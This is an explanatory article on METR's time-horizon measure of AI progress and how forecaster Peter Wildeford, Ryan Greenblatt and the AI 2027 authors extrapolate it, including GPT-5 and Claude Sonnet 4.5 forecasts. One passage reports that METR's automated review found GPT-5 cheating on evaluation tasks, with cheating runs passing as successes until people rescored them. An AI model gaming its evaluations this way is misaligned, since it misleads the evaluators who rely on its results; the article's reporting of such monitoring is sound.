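# Peter Wildeford on METR's time-horizon trend and the measurement of AI progress

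## What METR measures and why a forecaster uses it

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and AI policy researcher who writes the newsletter The Power Law. Since spring 2025, Wildeford has followed one measure of AI progress especially closely. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2023 to provide outside evaluations of leading AI models. Wildeford compares each new model with the trend set by earlier ones to judge whether progress is speeding up, slowing down or continuing at the same pace. Wildeford also extends the trend into the future to help estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, might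 arrive.

Wildeford has a strong public record as a forecaster. In the 2025 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and the forecasting platform Metaculus, Wildeford came first of 2,975 participants. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Thread 419* that Wildeford regularly finishes in the top 20 or so, which makes luck a poor explanation for the win. The record on AI questions alone is good but not as strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* ranks Wildeford 14th of 421 people who forecast that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and risk ratings.

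Wildeford also works in AI policy. Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, and moved there from Chief Advisory Executive to Chief Strategy Officer, as IAPS announced in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. In November 2025 Wildeford's Bluesky profile still listed IAPS as the place of work, and Wildeford posted there that month that the newsletter, then nine months old, had just over 5,000 subscribers (Wildeford, 2025). Wildeford is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which, according to MATS's mentor profile *Peter Wildeford*, builds bipartisan support for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence. Wildeford tells MATS applicants that the work is advocacy around AI safety, especially in Washington. Such an advocate has some reason to expect fast progress, but the forecasts are numerical,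 so readers can check them against METR's later measurements.

### Why measure AI in human time

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls METR's time-horizon graph "an industry wide obsession". Much of its appeal comes from the weakness of the alternatives. An ordinary benchmark scores models on a fixed set of problems. It tends to be too hard for every model at first and too easy for the good ones a year or two later, and there is no way to convert a score on the old benchmark into a score on its replacement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) set out METR's solution, which was to put every model on one scale based on how long the work would take a person.

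In *GPT-5*, Wildeford describes forecasting as "a matter of looking at past trendlines and then continuing them out". That requires a measure that can keep rising. A percentage score stops at 100, but a time horizon can in principle keep growing from hours to days and months, although in practice METR does not have enough long tasks. A forecaster can also predict a model's time horizon in hours before METR tests it, and anyone can then calculate how far off the prediction was.

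### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of mostly software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 for the study to measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step from a software developer's day and takes one to 30 seconds.

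The tasks vary widely in length. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script, and a one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

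METR paid skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt these tasks and timed them. Kwa and colleagues draw on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), where an ordinary average would give two and a half. The calculation excludes failed attempts, which made up nearly half of all attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR had no human time for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

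AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act, see the result and act again. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and each try counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score instead of a pass or fail, a try succeeds if it reaches human level, which METR defines for RE-Bench as the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

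Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the decline is fairly smooth if one counts length in doublings instead of minutes. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes, to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR knows t and the agent's results, and finds the h and β that best fit them. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the formula gives one half. The 50% time horizon is therefore the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

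For an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is 1.2 and the predicted rate is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%.

| Human time for the task | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
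|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 2.3 shorter | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 shorter | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 longer | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 longer | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 longer | 14% |

This agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at one hour. It fails more than a third of half-hour tasks and completes about one in seven eight-hour tasks.

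### Half the time, or four times in five

The first row of the table is the agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%. Setting P to 0.8 makes the term β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.6, gives a gap of about 2.3 doublings between t and h, so t is an hour halved 2.3 times, or about 12 minutes.

The fivefold gap is typical of real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69 in the formula. So a model with a headline horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five only on jobs of ten to fifteen minutes. The threshold barely affects the measured rate of progress, though, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

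That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve. In a January 2026 note, one of the paper's main authors at METR points out that improvement on very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon. The method can't yet measure much higher reliability. The curve in the example puts the 99% horizon at 18 seconds, but that number comes from the curve's shape rather than from any test of near-perfect reliability. By the note's estimate, a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

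### The first results

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had one of about two seconds. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that plot means a constant doubling time, which METR estimated at about seven months.

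The two end points are enough for a rough check. Going from two seconds to one hour is a factor of 1,800, or nearly eleven doublings. Over six years, that is one doubling every six and a half to seven months.

There were already signs that progress was speeding up. A later revision of the paper includes OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of about 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in this recent trend because it was based on only seven leading models, but o3 was clearly above the long-run trend line. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are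 growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR trusts the slope of the trend line more than the height of any point on it, because every model faces the same tasks. If those tasks suit AI unusually well, all the horizons will be too long together, and the line will move up without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error of this kind would shift the date of any given milestone by only about two years, since it equals 3.3 doublings at seven months each. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data that found steady doubling times but much less reliable individual horizons.

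The shared error is less of a problem when Wildeford forecasts what METR will measure for the next model than when he forecasts AGI. METR tests the new model on the same tasks as the old ones, but a forecast of AGI relies on the time horizon also reflecting what models can do outside METR's task suite.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work an AI system can do, not how long the system can run. The January 2026 note defines it as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate", where "they" are AI systems. The note first rejects the most common misreading, that a model with a two-hour horizon can work on its own for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program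 in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. An agent can also run all night without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

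The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which third a job falls into can get far more out of such a model than the average suggests.

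The two-hour figure is based on the times of people who started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix the same issues, and the AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, two hours of a contractor's work might take someone who knows the code seven to 24 minutes.

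All of these figures also come from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has applied the method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those screen-based tasks. The January note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

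## Spring 2025: from METR's trend to a forecast of AGI

METR's paper extended its trend only to a time horizon of one month. In *Forecaster reacts*, a newsletter post from April 2025, Wildeford extended the trend towards AGI and asked whether AI would replace "basically all human labor by the end of 2031". METR's data can't settle that alone, because they don't show how long a task an AI must manage to count as AGI. Wildeford had to choose a length, as does anyone who forecasts this way.

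Wildeford built a simulation and put the code online. Its description, *METR Timelines Model*, lists AI's starting capabilities, the capabilities AGI would require, and the rate of progress as the main uncertainties. The underlying calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The arithmetic

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in March 2025 to a one-month horizon takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months, until mid-2029. At four months per doubling, roughly the pace of the newest models at the time, it takes 30 months, until late summer 2027. METR's own extrapolation, which *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* quotes, puts the one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

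A month is a modest standard for AGI, since many jobs involve projects that take a year or more. The table shows how longer targets change the forecast date, with a work year counted as 2,000 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Target horizon | Doublings from one hour | Seven months each | Four months each | Seven months, then 10% shorter each time |
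|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 7.4 | July 2029 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| One work year | 11.0 | August 2031 | November 2028 | March 2029 |
| Ten work years | 14.3 | July 2033 | December 2029 | September 2029 |

The doubling time affects the forecast date more than an equal percentage change in any other input, because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. Shortening it by 10% brings the date for a one-month target forward by five months, while shortening the target by 10% brings it forward by only one. But forecasters disagree far more about the target than about the doubling time. Raising the target from a month to ten years multiplies it by 120, which adds four years if the doubling time is seven months. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four saves almost two years on the one-month target and three and a half on the ten-year one. The starting horizon matters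 least, since even a twofold error in it moves the date by only one doubling time.

According to METR's January 2026 note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months. That is faster than either constant rate in the table, though nine months is a short period from which to forecast a decade.

### From one date to a range of dates

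Wildeford's model uses Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a range instead of a single value, then repeatedly draws a random value from every range and calculates a date for AGI. One run might draw a doubling time of five months and a target of 500 hours, which puts AGI in December 2028. Another might draw seven months and 5,000 hours, which puts it in May 2032. After many runs the dates form a distribution, and half of them fall before the median.

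Another developer turned the code into an interactive app, *AGI Timelines Model (METR)*, which runs 100,000 draws by default and has settings for several more adjustments. One setting is for reliability. A forecaster who thinks AGI should succeed four times in five has to start from the 80% horizon, which is about five times shorter, and that adds 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the slower pace. The elicitation setting shortens the forecast to allow for the possibility that better tools and prompts would get more out of a model than METR's tests did. The task complexity setting accounts for the difference between METR's tasks and harder ones.

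Using many draws makes the graph smooth but doesn't improve the ranges, which remain the forecaster's judgment. Wildeford did not present the result as precise, and in an interview soon after the post described a very wide range of futures, from AI not amounting to much for a long time to AI taking all our jobs within a few years.

### Can software stand in for other work?

Wildeford's main caveat concerns METR's focus on software engineering. "I would guess that software engineering skills overestimate total progress on AGI," Wildeford writes in *Forecaster reacts*, because these skills are easier to train than others. Automated tests can check code in seconds, so a model in training can attempt a task, get the result and try again many times. Most work doesn't provide such quick feedback. In the interview, Wildeford gave the example of podcast guests, who learn whether they did well only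 once the episode is out, when it is too late to change anything.

METR's own evidence supports the caveat. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but could not easily be used as it stood, because its tests, formatting or general quality fell short. Automatic scoring misses such faults, so even within software a high score can overstate how useful the work is.

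A more recent sign of how much checkability matters comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE means software engineering. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is a forecast about a favourable class of tasks, but such a large gap between these and other software tasks would mean that no single time horizon describes even software.

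How much the caveat delays the forecast date for AGI depends on whether models lag on messy work by a fixed distance or improve at it more slowly. METR found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight. If both kinds of skill improve at the same rate, a lag of that size would add 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years at seven months each. If models improve more slowly at messy work, the gap keeps widening, and a forecast based on software tasks could be off by much more.

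A similar disagreement concerns what a one-month software horizon would mean. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* stresses the gaps between METR's tasks and real work, and concludes that the study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. A commenter on the LessWrong post calls this quite wrong, arguing that an AI that could do what a smart intern does in the first month would make AGI within a few years much more plausible, though not certain.

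A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that *Forecaster reacts* misses why forecasters give software so much weight. The reader accepted that coding skill is a poor measure of AGI but argued that it speeds up AI research, which could then produce the missing skills. Wildeford had touched on this in the interview, where he raised the possibility of a "runaway feedback loop" in which AI that is good at programming helps to build stronger AI.

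The main question is how much extra research the extra programming makes possible. Another reader in the same discussion doubted that AI companies are short of programmers, and thought the real limit was computing power for experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a rough estimate, assuming that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research and development by January 2026. If AI does a fraction f of the work, the same people can get through 1/(1 − f) times as much, so automating a quarter of the work multiplies their output by 1.33 and automating half doubles it. The model treats growth in computing power separately, and METR calls the inputs "basically educated guesses".

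On this argument, Wildeford's caveat is a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-month software horizon could take over most office jobs. It is a weaker reason to expect a long wait after a model reaches that horizon, because the doubling time might shrink.

### AI 2027 and the accelerating curve

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast with a shrinking doubling time, also appeared in April 2025. The AI Futures Project wrote it as a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story is based on a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. A superhuman coder is a narrower target than AGI, so the forecast's dates are not directly comparable with Wildeford's.

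According to *Comments on AI 2027*, 2027 was roughly the forecasters' single most likely year for the superhuman coder, but their medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The median can be much later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took the forecast's code apart. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist. The simpler of the two methods in the code starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives about 40% probability to exponential growth, where the doubling time stays the same, and about 40% to superexponential growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The two main forecasters chose very different targets, one of them a month and a half and the other ten years.

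Superexponential growth of this kind has an odd consequence. With a first doubling time of T₀, the time needed for n doublings is

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches ten times T₀. With T₀ at 4.5 months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. This is also why the dates in the last column of the table above are so close together. The curve passes every possible target by January 2031, so raising the target from one month to ten years delays the date by less than a year and a half. titotal describes a test by a Reddit user who cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder in the simulation was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

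The AI Futures Project expected acceleration partly because a long project may need few skills that a shorter one doesn't, so going from a week to a year could be easier than going from an hour to a week. titotal is sceptical, since models learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. On its blog, the AI Futures Project also argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually reach infinity. A reader there objected that beating one person's whole career would be enough, which would take a long but finite horizon, such as ten years for someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software.

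The model then adds the effect of AI on the speed of research as a separate step, so even the version labelled exponential accelerates. METR chose not to forecast from an accelerating trend. In the discussion under *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on the Alignment Forum, a member of the team explained that such a forecast would have been too speculative for an academic paper, because it would depend heavily on prior beliefs.

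titotal's most useful demonstration for anyone extending METR's trend uses two curves, each with three adjustable numbers. Both accelerate, and both fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other has reached only a few months by then. The data from before mid-2025 could not tell them apart, so the choice between them had to come from arguments about how AI progress works.

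Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, accepted several corrections, including that a graph the team had shared did not show a typical run of the model. Lifland defended the approach as the "least bad" one available and thought titotal's slower curve less plausible than the team's own. By then an updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's later *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but acknowledges a few mistakes.

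Lifland is right that leaving acceleration out is also an assumption. But titotal's point about the data still holds, and it also applies to the group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). METR pointed out in its January note that changing one setting in that model, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

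Forecasts that stay closer to METR's straight line depend less on such a setting, but they still assume a shape for the curve. One commenter under titotal's critique had made a forecast from METR's paper with a median of 2030 and less than 10% on 2027, and admitted that it, too, allowed for too little uncertainty about the type of curve. The curve could also flatten, since, as a reader of Wildeford's post complained, an exponential looks much like the lower half of an S-curve. METR's data had shown no flattening by January 2026, and *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptical piece, was updated that year with the note "It looks like I was wrong!"

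## August to November 2025: forecasts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they treated the release as a test of whether AI progress was holding up. Wildeford reviewed the model the next day and called it "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Wildeford argued that GPT-5 performed about as well as earlier results suggested it would, and should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations.

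### The forecast and the measurement

According to a footnote, Wildeford's model had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5 (90% interval 1.4 to 4.4 hours), and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes (margin of error about 1 to 4.5 hours). The forecast was 27% too high, which is about a third of a doubling, or ten weeks of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months.

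This was a good forecast, but the interval was wide enough to make a miss unlikely. OpenAI's previous leading model, o3, came out on 16 April 2025, and METR put its horizon at 92 minutes. The bottom of Wildeford's interval is 84 minutes, so GPT-5 could have been slightly worse than o3 and still fallen inside it. GPT-5 would have exceeded the top only if horizons had doubled faster than every 74 days, nearly three times the long-run pace. Much of this width is unavoidable because METR's own measurement is so uncertain.

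The interval also extends an hour and a half either side of the forecast, although horizons grow by doubling. It therefore leaves room for a full doubling below the forecast but only 0.6 of a doubling above it, so it allows less for unexpectedly fast progress than for unexpectedly slow progress. Wildeford published the forecast and the result together, so readers can't confirm from the post alone that the forecast came first.

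### Why one release could not settle the pace

Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and signs of a faster pace in 2024, closer to four months for the newest models. Wildeford's post doesn't compare GPT-5 with these two rates, but the arithmetic is short. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. Seven months is about 213 days and four months about 122, so the two rates predict:

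92 × 2^(113/213) = 133 minutes, or 2 hours 13 minutes

92 × 2^(113/122) = 175 minutes, or 2 hours 55 minutes

The slower rate's prediction is within four minutes of METR's figure. But both predictions fall well within METR's margin of error, and they differ by a factor of only 1.3. In its January 2026 note, METR puts the error on its horizons at about a factor of two each way and says it makes little sense to care about differences of 10–20% between models. Predictions from the two rates would not differ by a factor of two until about 284 days after o3's release, in late January 2026.

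Wildeford's forecast is almost exactly what the faster rate gives, though the post doesn't explain which rate the model used.

Even the close match with the slower rate depends on how METR scored GPT-5. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread where tdko collected METR's figures as they came out, noted that GPT-5 would have reached 161 minutes rather than 137 without "spurious failures", meaning runs that failed for reasons other than the model's ability. An increase from 92 to 137 minutes in 113 days implies a doubling time of about 197 days, while an increase to 161 implies about 140. The treatment of a few failed runs can therefore move the estimate most of the way from the slower rate to the faster one.

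GPT-5's 80% horizon was less impressive, at 25 minutes against 20 for o3. tdko took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, whose graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. That would have required a nearly tenfold increase in under five months. One of the creators of the model behind the graph replied that the graph was a simplified version of it and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central path, but agreed that progress looked slower than in *AI 2027*. METR's 25-minute estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes.

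Distinguishing the two rates required data from more models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's January 2026 revision found that since 2024, horizons had been doubling much faster than every seven months.

### Formal tests and expert impressions

Wildeford did not rely on the time horizon alone. The post also covers five other benchmarks or pairs of benchmarks.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5's result, according to Wildeford |
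|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | Below Claude Opus 4.1 |
| GPQA | PhD-level science questions | About level with Gemini and Grok |
| ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | No better than Grok 4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | An advance, in line with the trend |
| Deep Research Bench | Research and analysis | First, by less than the margin of error |

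Wildeford describes all of this as on trend, but the post gives a numerical forecast only for the time horizon. GPT-5 set no new record in software engineering or abstract reasoning, so calling those results "on trend" means little more than that they were unsurprising.

Formal tests are useful because anyone can repeat them and compare the scores. But Wildeford considers them limited because they work best on verifiable tasks, which have a clear answer that a program can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, also works best on these tasks, so tests concentrate on the skills that are improving fastest. Test questions may also leak into the training data, letting a model score well by reproducing memorized answers.

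METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation detected many cases of cheating. A cheating run can look like a success, so METR has people check suspicious runs and rescore them before it calculates a model's time horizon.

Wildeford's other kind of evidence is "vibes", the impressions of people who try a model on new and open-ended problems. A good tester can notice whether a model adapts, admits uncertainty or invents facts, which formal tests often miss. But testers disagree, and many are poor judges. GPT-5 narrowly led LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, but Wildeford gives this little weight because most voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one. Wildeford also does not trust early-access users who praise every release.

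Testers with a good record in their own fields were lukewarm about GPT-5. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematical work. Jesse Richardson, whom Wildeford calls the world's best election forecaster, did not find it good at forecasting elections.

Experts can misjudge an AI model they use every day. In a randomised trial that METR describes in the same progress report, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools made them faster. The trial covered early-2025 tools and developers working on code they knew well, and it did not test how well they could compare models. Its results are still a good reason not to trust impressions over a measurement.

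### An unchanged median of 2033

Wildeford concluded that AI progress was "moving exactly as fast as I thought before" and kept 2033 as his median date for AGI. The post doesn't define AGI, although the date depends heavily on the definition.

A reader objected in the comments that an on-trend result should move the median later, not leave it unchanged. The reader argued that such a result should make the forecaster more confident, which would narrow the range of dates around the same mean. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, so the mean is later than the median. Narrowing the range without changing the mean moves the median later, closer to the mean. The reader added that the effect might be very small.

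A standard distribution with a long right tail, the lognormal, shows how small. Its mean and median are related by

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. Suppose the median is eight years away and σ is 0.8. The mean is then 11.0 years. If σ falls to 0.7 and the mean stays the same, the median becomes 8.6 years, a delay of about seven months. One noisy measurement would probably reduce the spread by much less than that, so a forecaster who gives the median as a whole year could reasonably leave it alone.

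The mean can change even if the median doesn't. If a result removes equal probability from the dates before and after 2033, the median stays the same, but the mean can get earlier because the late dates are so far away. So the right response depends on which scenarios GPT-5 made less likely. Wildeford names one, a rapid takeoff driven by reinforcement learning, and making that less likely should push the median later. An unchanged median makes sense if GPT-5 also made a long stall less likely by about the same amount. The post doesn't argue this, though it is plausible.

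### The leap that didn't come

The takeoff scenario dated from December 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated o3 with much better results than people had expected. o3 was one of a new generation of models that reason at length before answering, and some forecasters thought companies could improve these models very quickly by scaling up reinforcement learning. Wildeford now considered this very unlikely: "If ultrafast scaling was true, GPT-5 should have leapt."

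Ryan Greenblatt had taken the same possibility seriously. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he writes that very fast progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. That would have required a doubling every 47 days after o3. Eight hours is well above the top of METR's range for GPT-5, so although the measurement couldn't distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one, it is good evidence against a 47-day one.

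It is less clear that GPT-5 can "rule out" rapid gains from reinforcement learning, as Wildeford also puts it, because OpenAI may not have been trying to build the strongest model it could. The post itself gives reasons to think so. Wildeford lists four ways to improve a model:

- more pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text
- more reinforcement learning afterwards
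- more computing time to think about each question
- better scaffolding, such as web search and other tools

GPT-4 supposedly used ten times as much effective computing power as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 ten times as much as GPT-4. Another tenfold increase was probably impossible before the end of 2025, when OpenAI expected to finish the first phase of Stargate, its data-centre project. GPT-5 also responded so fast that Wildeford suspected it used a smaller base model than GPT-4.5, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

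OpenAI had a commercial reason to build such a model. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and by Wildeford's estimate about 98% of them paid nothing. For most of them, a fast, cheap model that invented fewer facts was more useful than one that was better at research mathematics. Revenue was also growing quickly. Wildeford now expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $32 billion by the end of 2025, compared with the roughly $17 billion the companies had projected at the start of the year. A reader of Greenblatt's post similarly suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible. GPT-5 therefore shows that OpenAI had not released a product with very rapid gains by August 2025, but it doesn't show that the method can't produce them.

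Wildeford could not tell from GPT-5 whether larger pre-training runs would still improve models much. They might if OpenAI had passed over the larger GPT-4.5 as a base only to save time and money, but if the larger base didn't help, pre-training might be close to exhausted. Wildeford was also unsure whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems would improve writing, research and analysis, which can't be scored automatically. In Wildeford's experience, GPT-5's writing got worse when it thought for longer. Progress on using a computer to book flights or manage a budget also seemed underwhelming.

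### Marcus and Greenblatt on the same release

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claim that scaling alone will produce AGI, read much of the same evidence as a defeat for the optimists. In *GPT-5 hot take*, he credited the model with good progress on many fronts but saw no giant leap. He pointed to Grok 4's higher score on ARC-AGI-2 and called the prospect of AGI in 2027 increasingly remote. He went further in a New York Times essay, arguing that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that governments should rethink their policies.

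Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes and answers the essay at length in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025). He objects that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 for efficiency, so it was a poor test of what a much larger model could do. GPT-5 also looked less impressive because the many models released since GPT-4 had already delivered part of the improvement. By METR's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5's was 27 times as long, or one doubling every six months.

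Marcus and Wildeford were closer on dates than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz reports that Marcus expected AGI in roughly eight to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2040. Wildeford's median was 2033, the early end of that range. The Times essay gave no timeline, so its readers could easily have missed this. Meanwhile, Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, was calling the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Neither forecast supports that conclusion unless "imminent" means within a year or two.

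Greenblatt's reading was closer to Wildeford's but led to a different update. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The 2025 figure might reflect a single jump with o3, followed by a return to roughly the historical rate. METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 imply a doubling time of 197 days, which fits that explanation, though two models are limited evidence. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

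Greenblatt based the dates on when the 80% horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours. Getting there from GPT-5's 25 minutes takes 8.6 doublings, or four years at 170 days each. Greenblatt thought that automating research engineering would probably take about two more years after that, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half, though AI's own contribution could shorten these gaps.

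Greenblatt therefore cut the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt accepted that there was a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, on the grounds that on-trend results should make a forecaster more confident in extrapolating, but thought the loss of the fastest scenarios outweighed it. The new forecast has less probability on very early dates and a slightly later median, much as Wildeford's reader had in mind. Greenblatt's case for changing the forecast is more convincing than Wildeford's for leaving it alone, mainly because Greenblatt gave numbers for the fast scenario both before and after the evidence against it came in.

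### The forecast for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. On Bluesky on 7 October, Wildeford (2025) rejected the claim that GPT-5 had proved the end of scaling and offered the new model as another test. He forecast that METR would find "Claude 4.5" to have a horizon of two to four hours. Sonnet was the only Claude 4.5 model at the time.

METR's figure was 1 hour 53 minutes, seven minutes below the range. Its update log lists Sonnet 4.5 under 30 September, a week before the forecast. METR probably published the result later, since it says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and the log's date for o3 also matches that model's release.

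The same two rates, continued from o3, give these predictions for both models:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Days after o3's release | 113 | 166 |
| Doubling every seven months | 2h 13m | 2h 38m |
| Doubling every four months | 2h 55m | 3h 57m |
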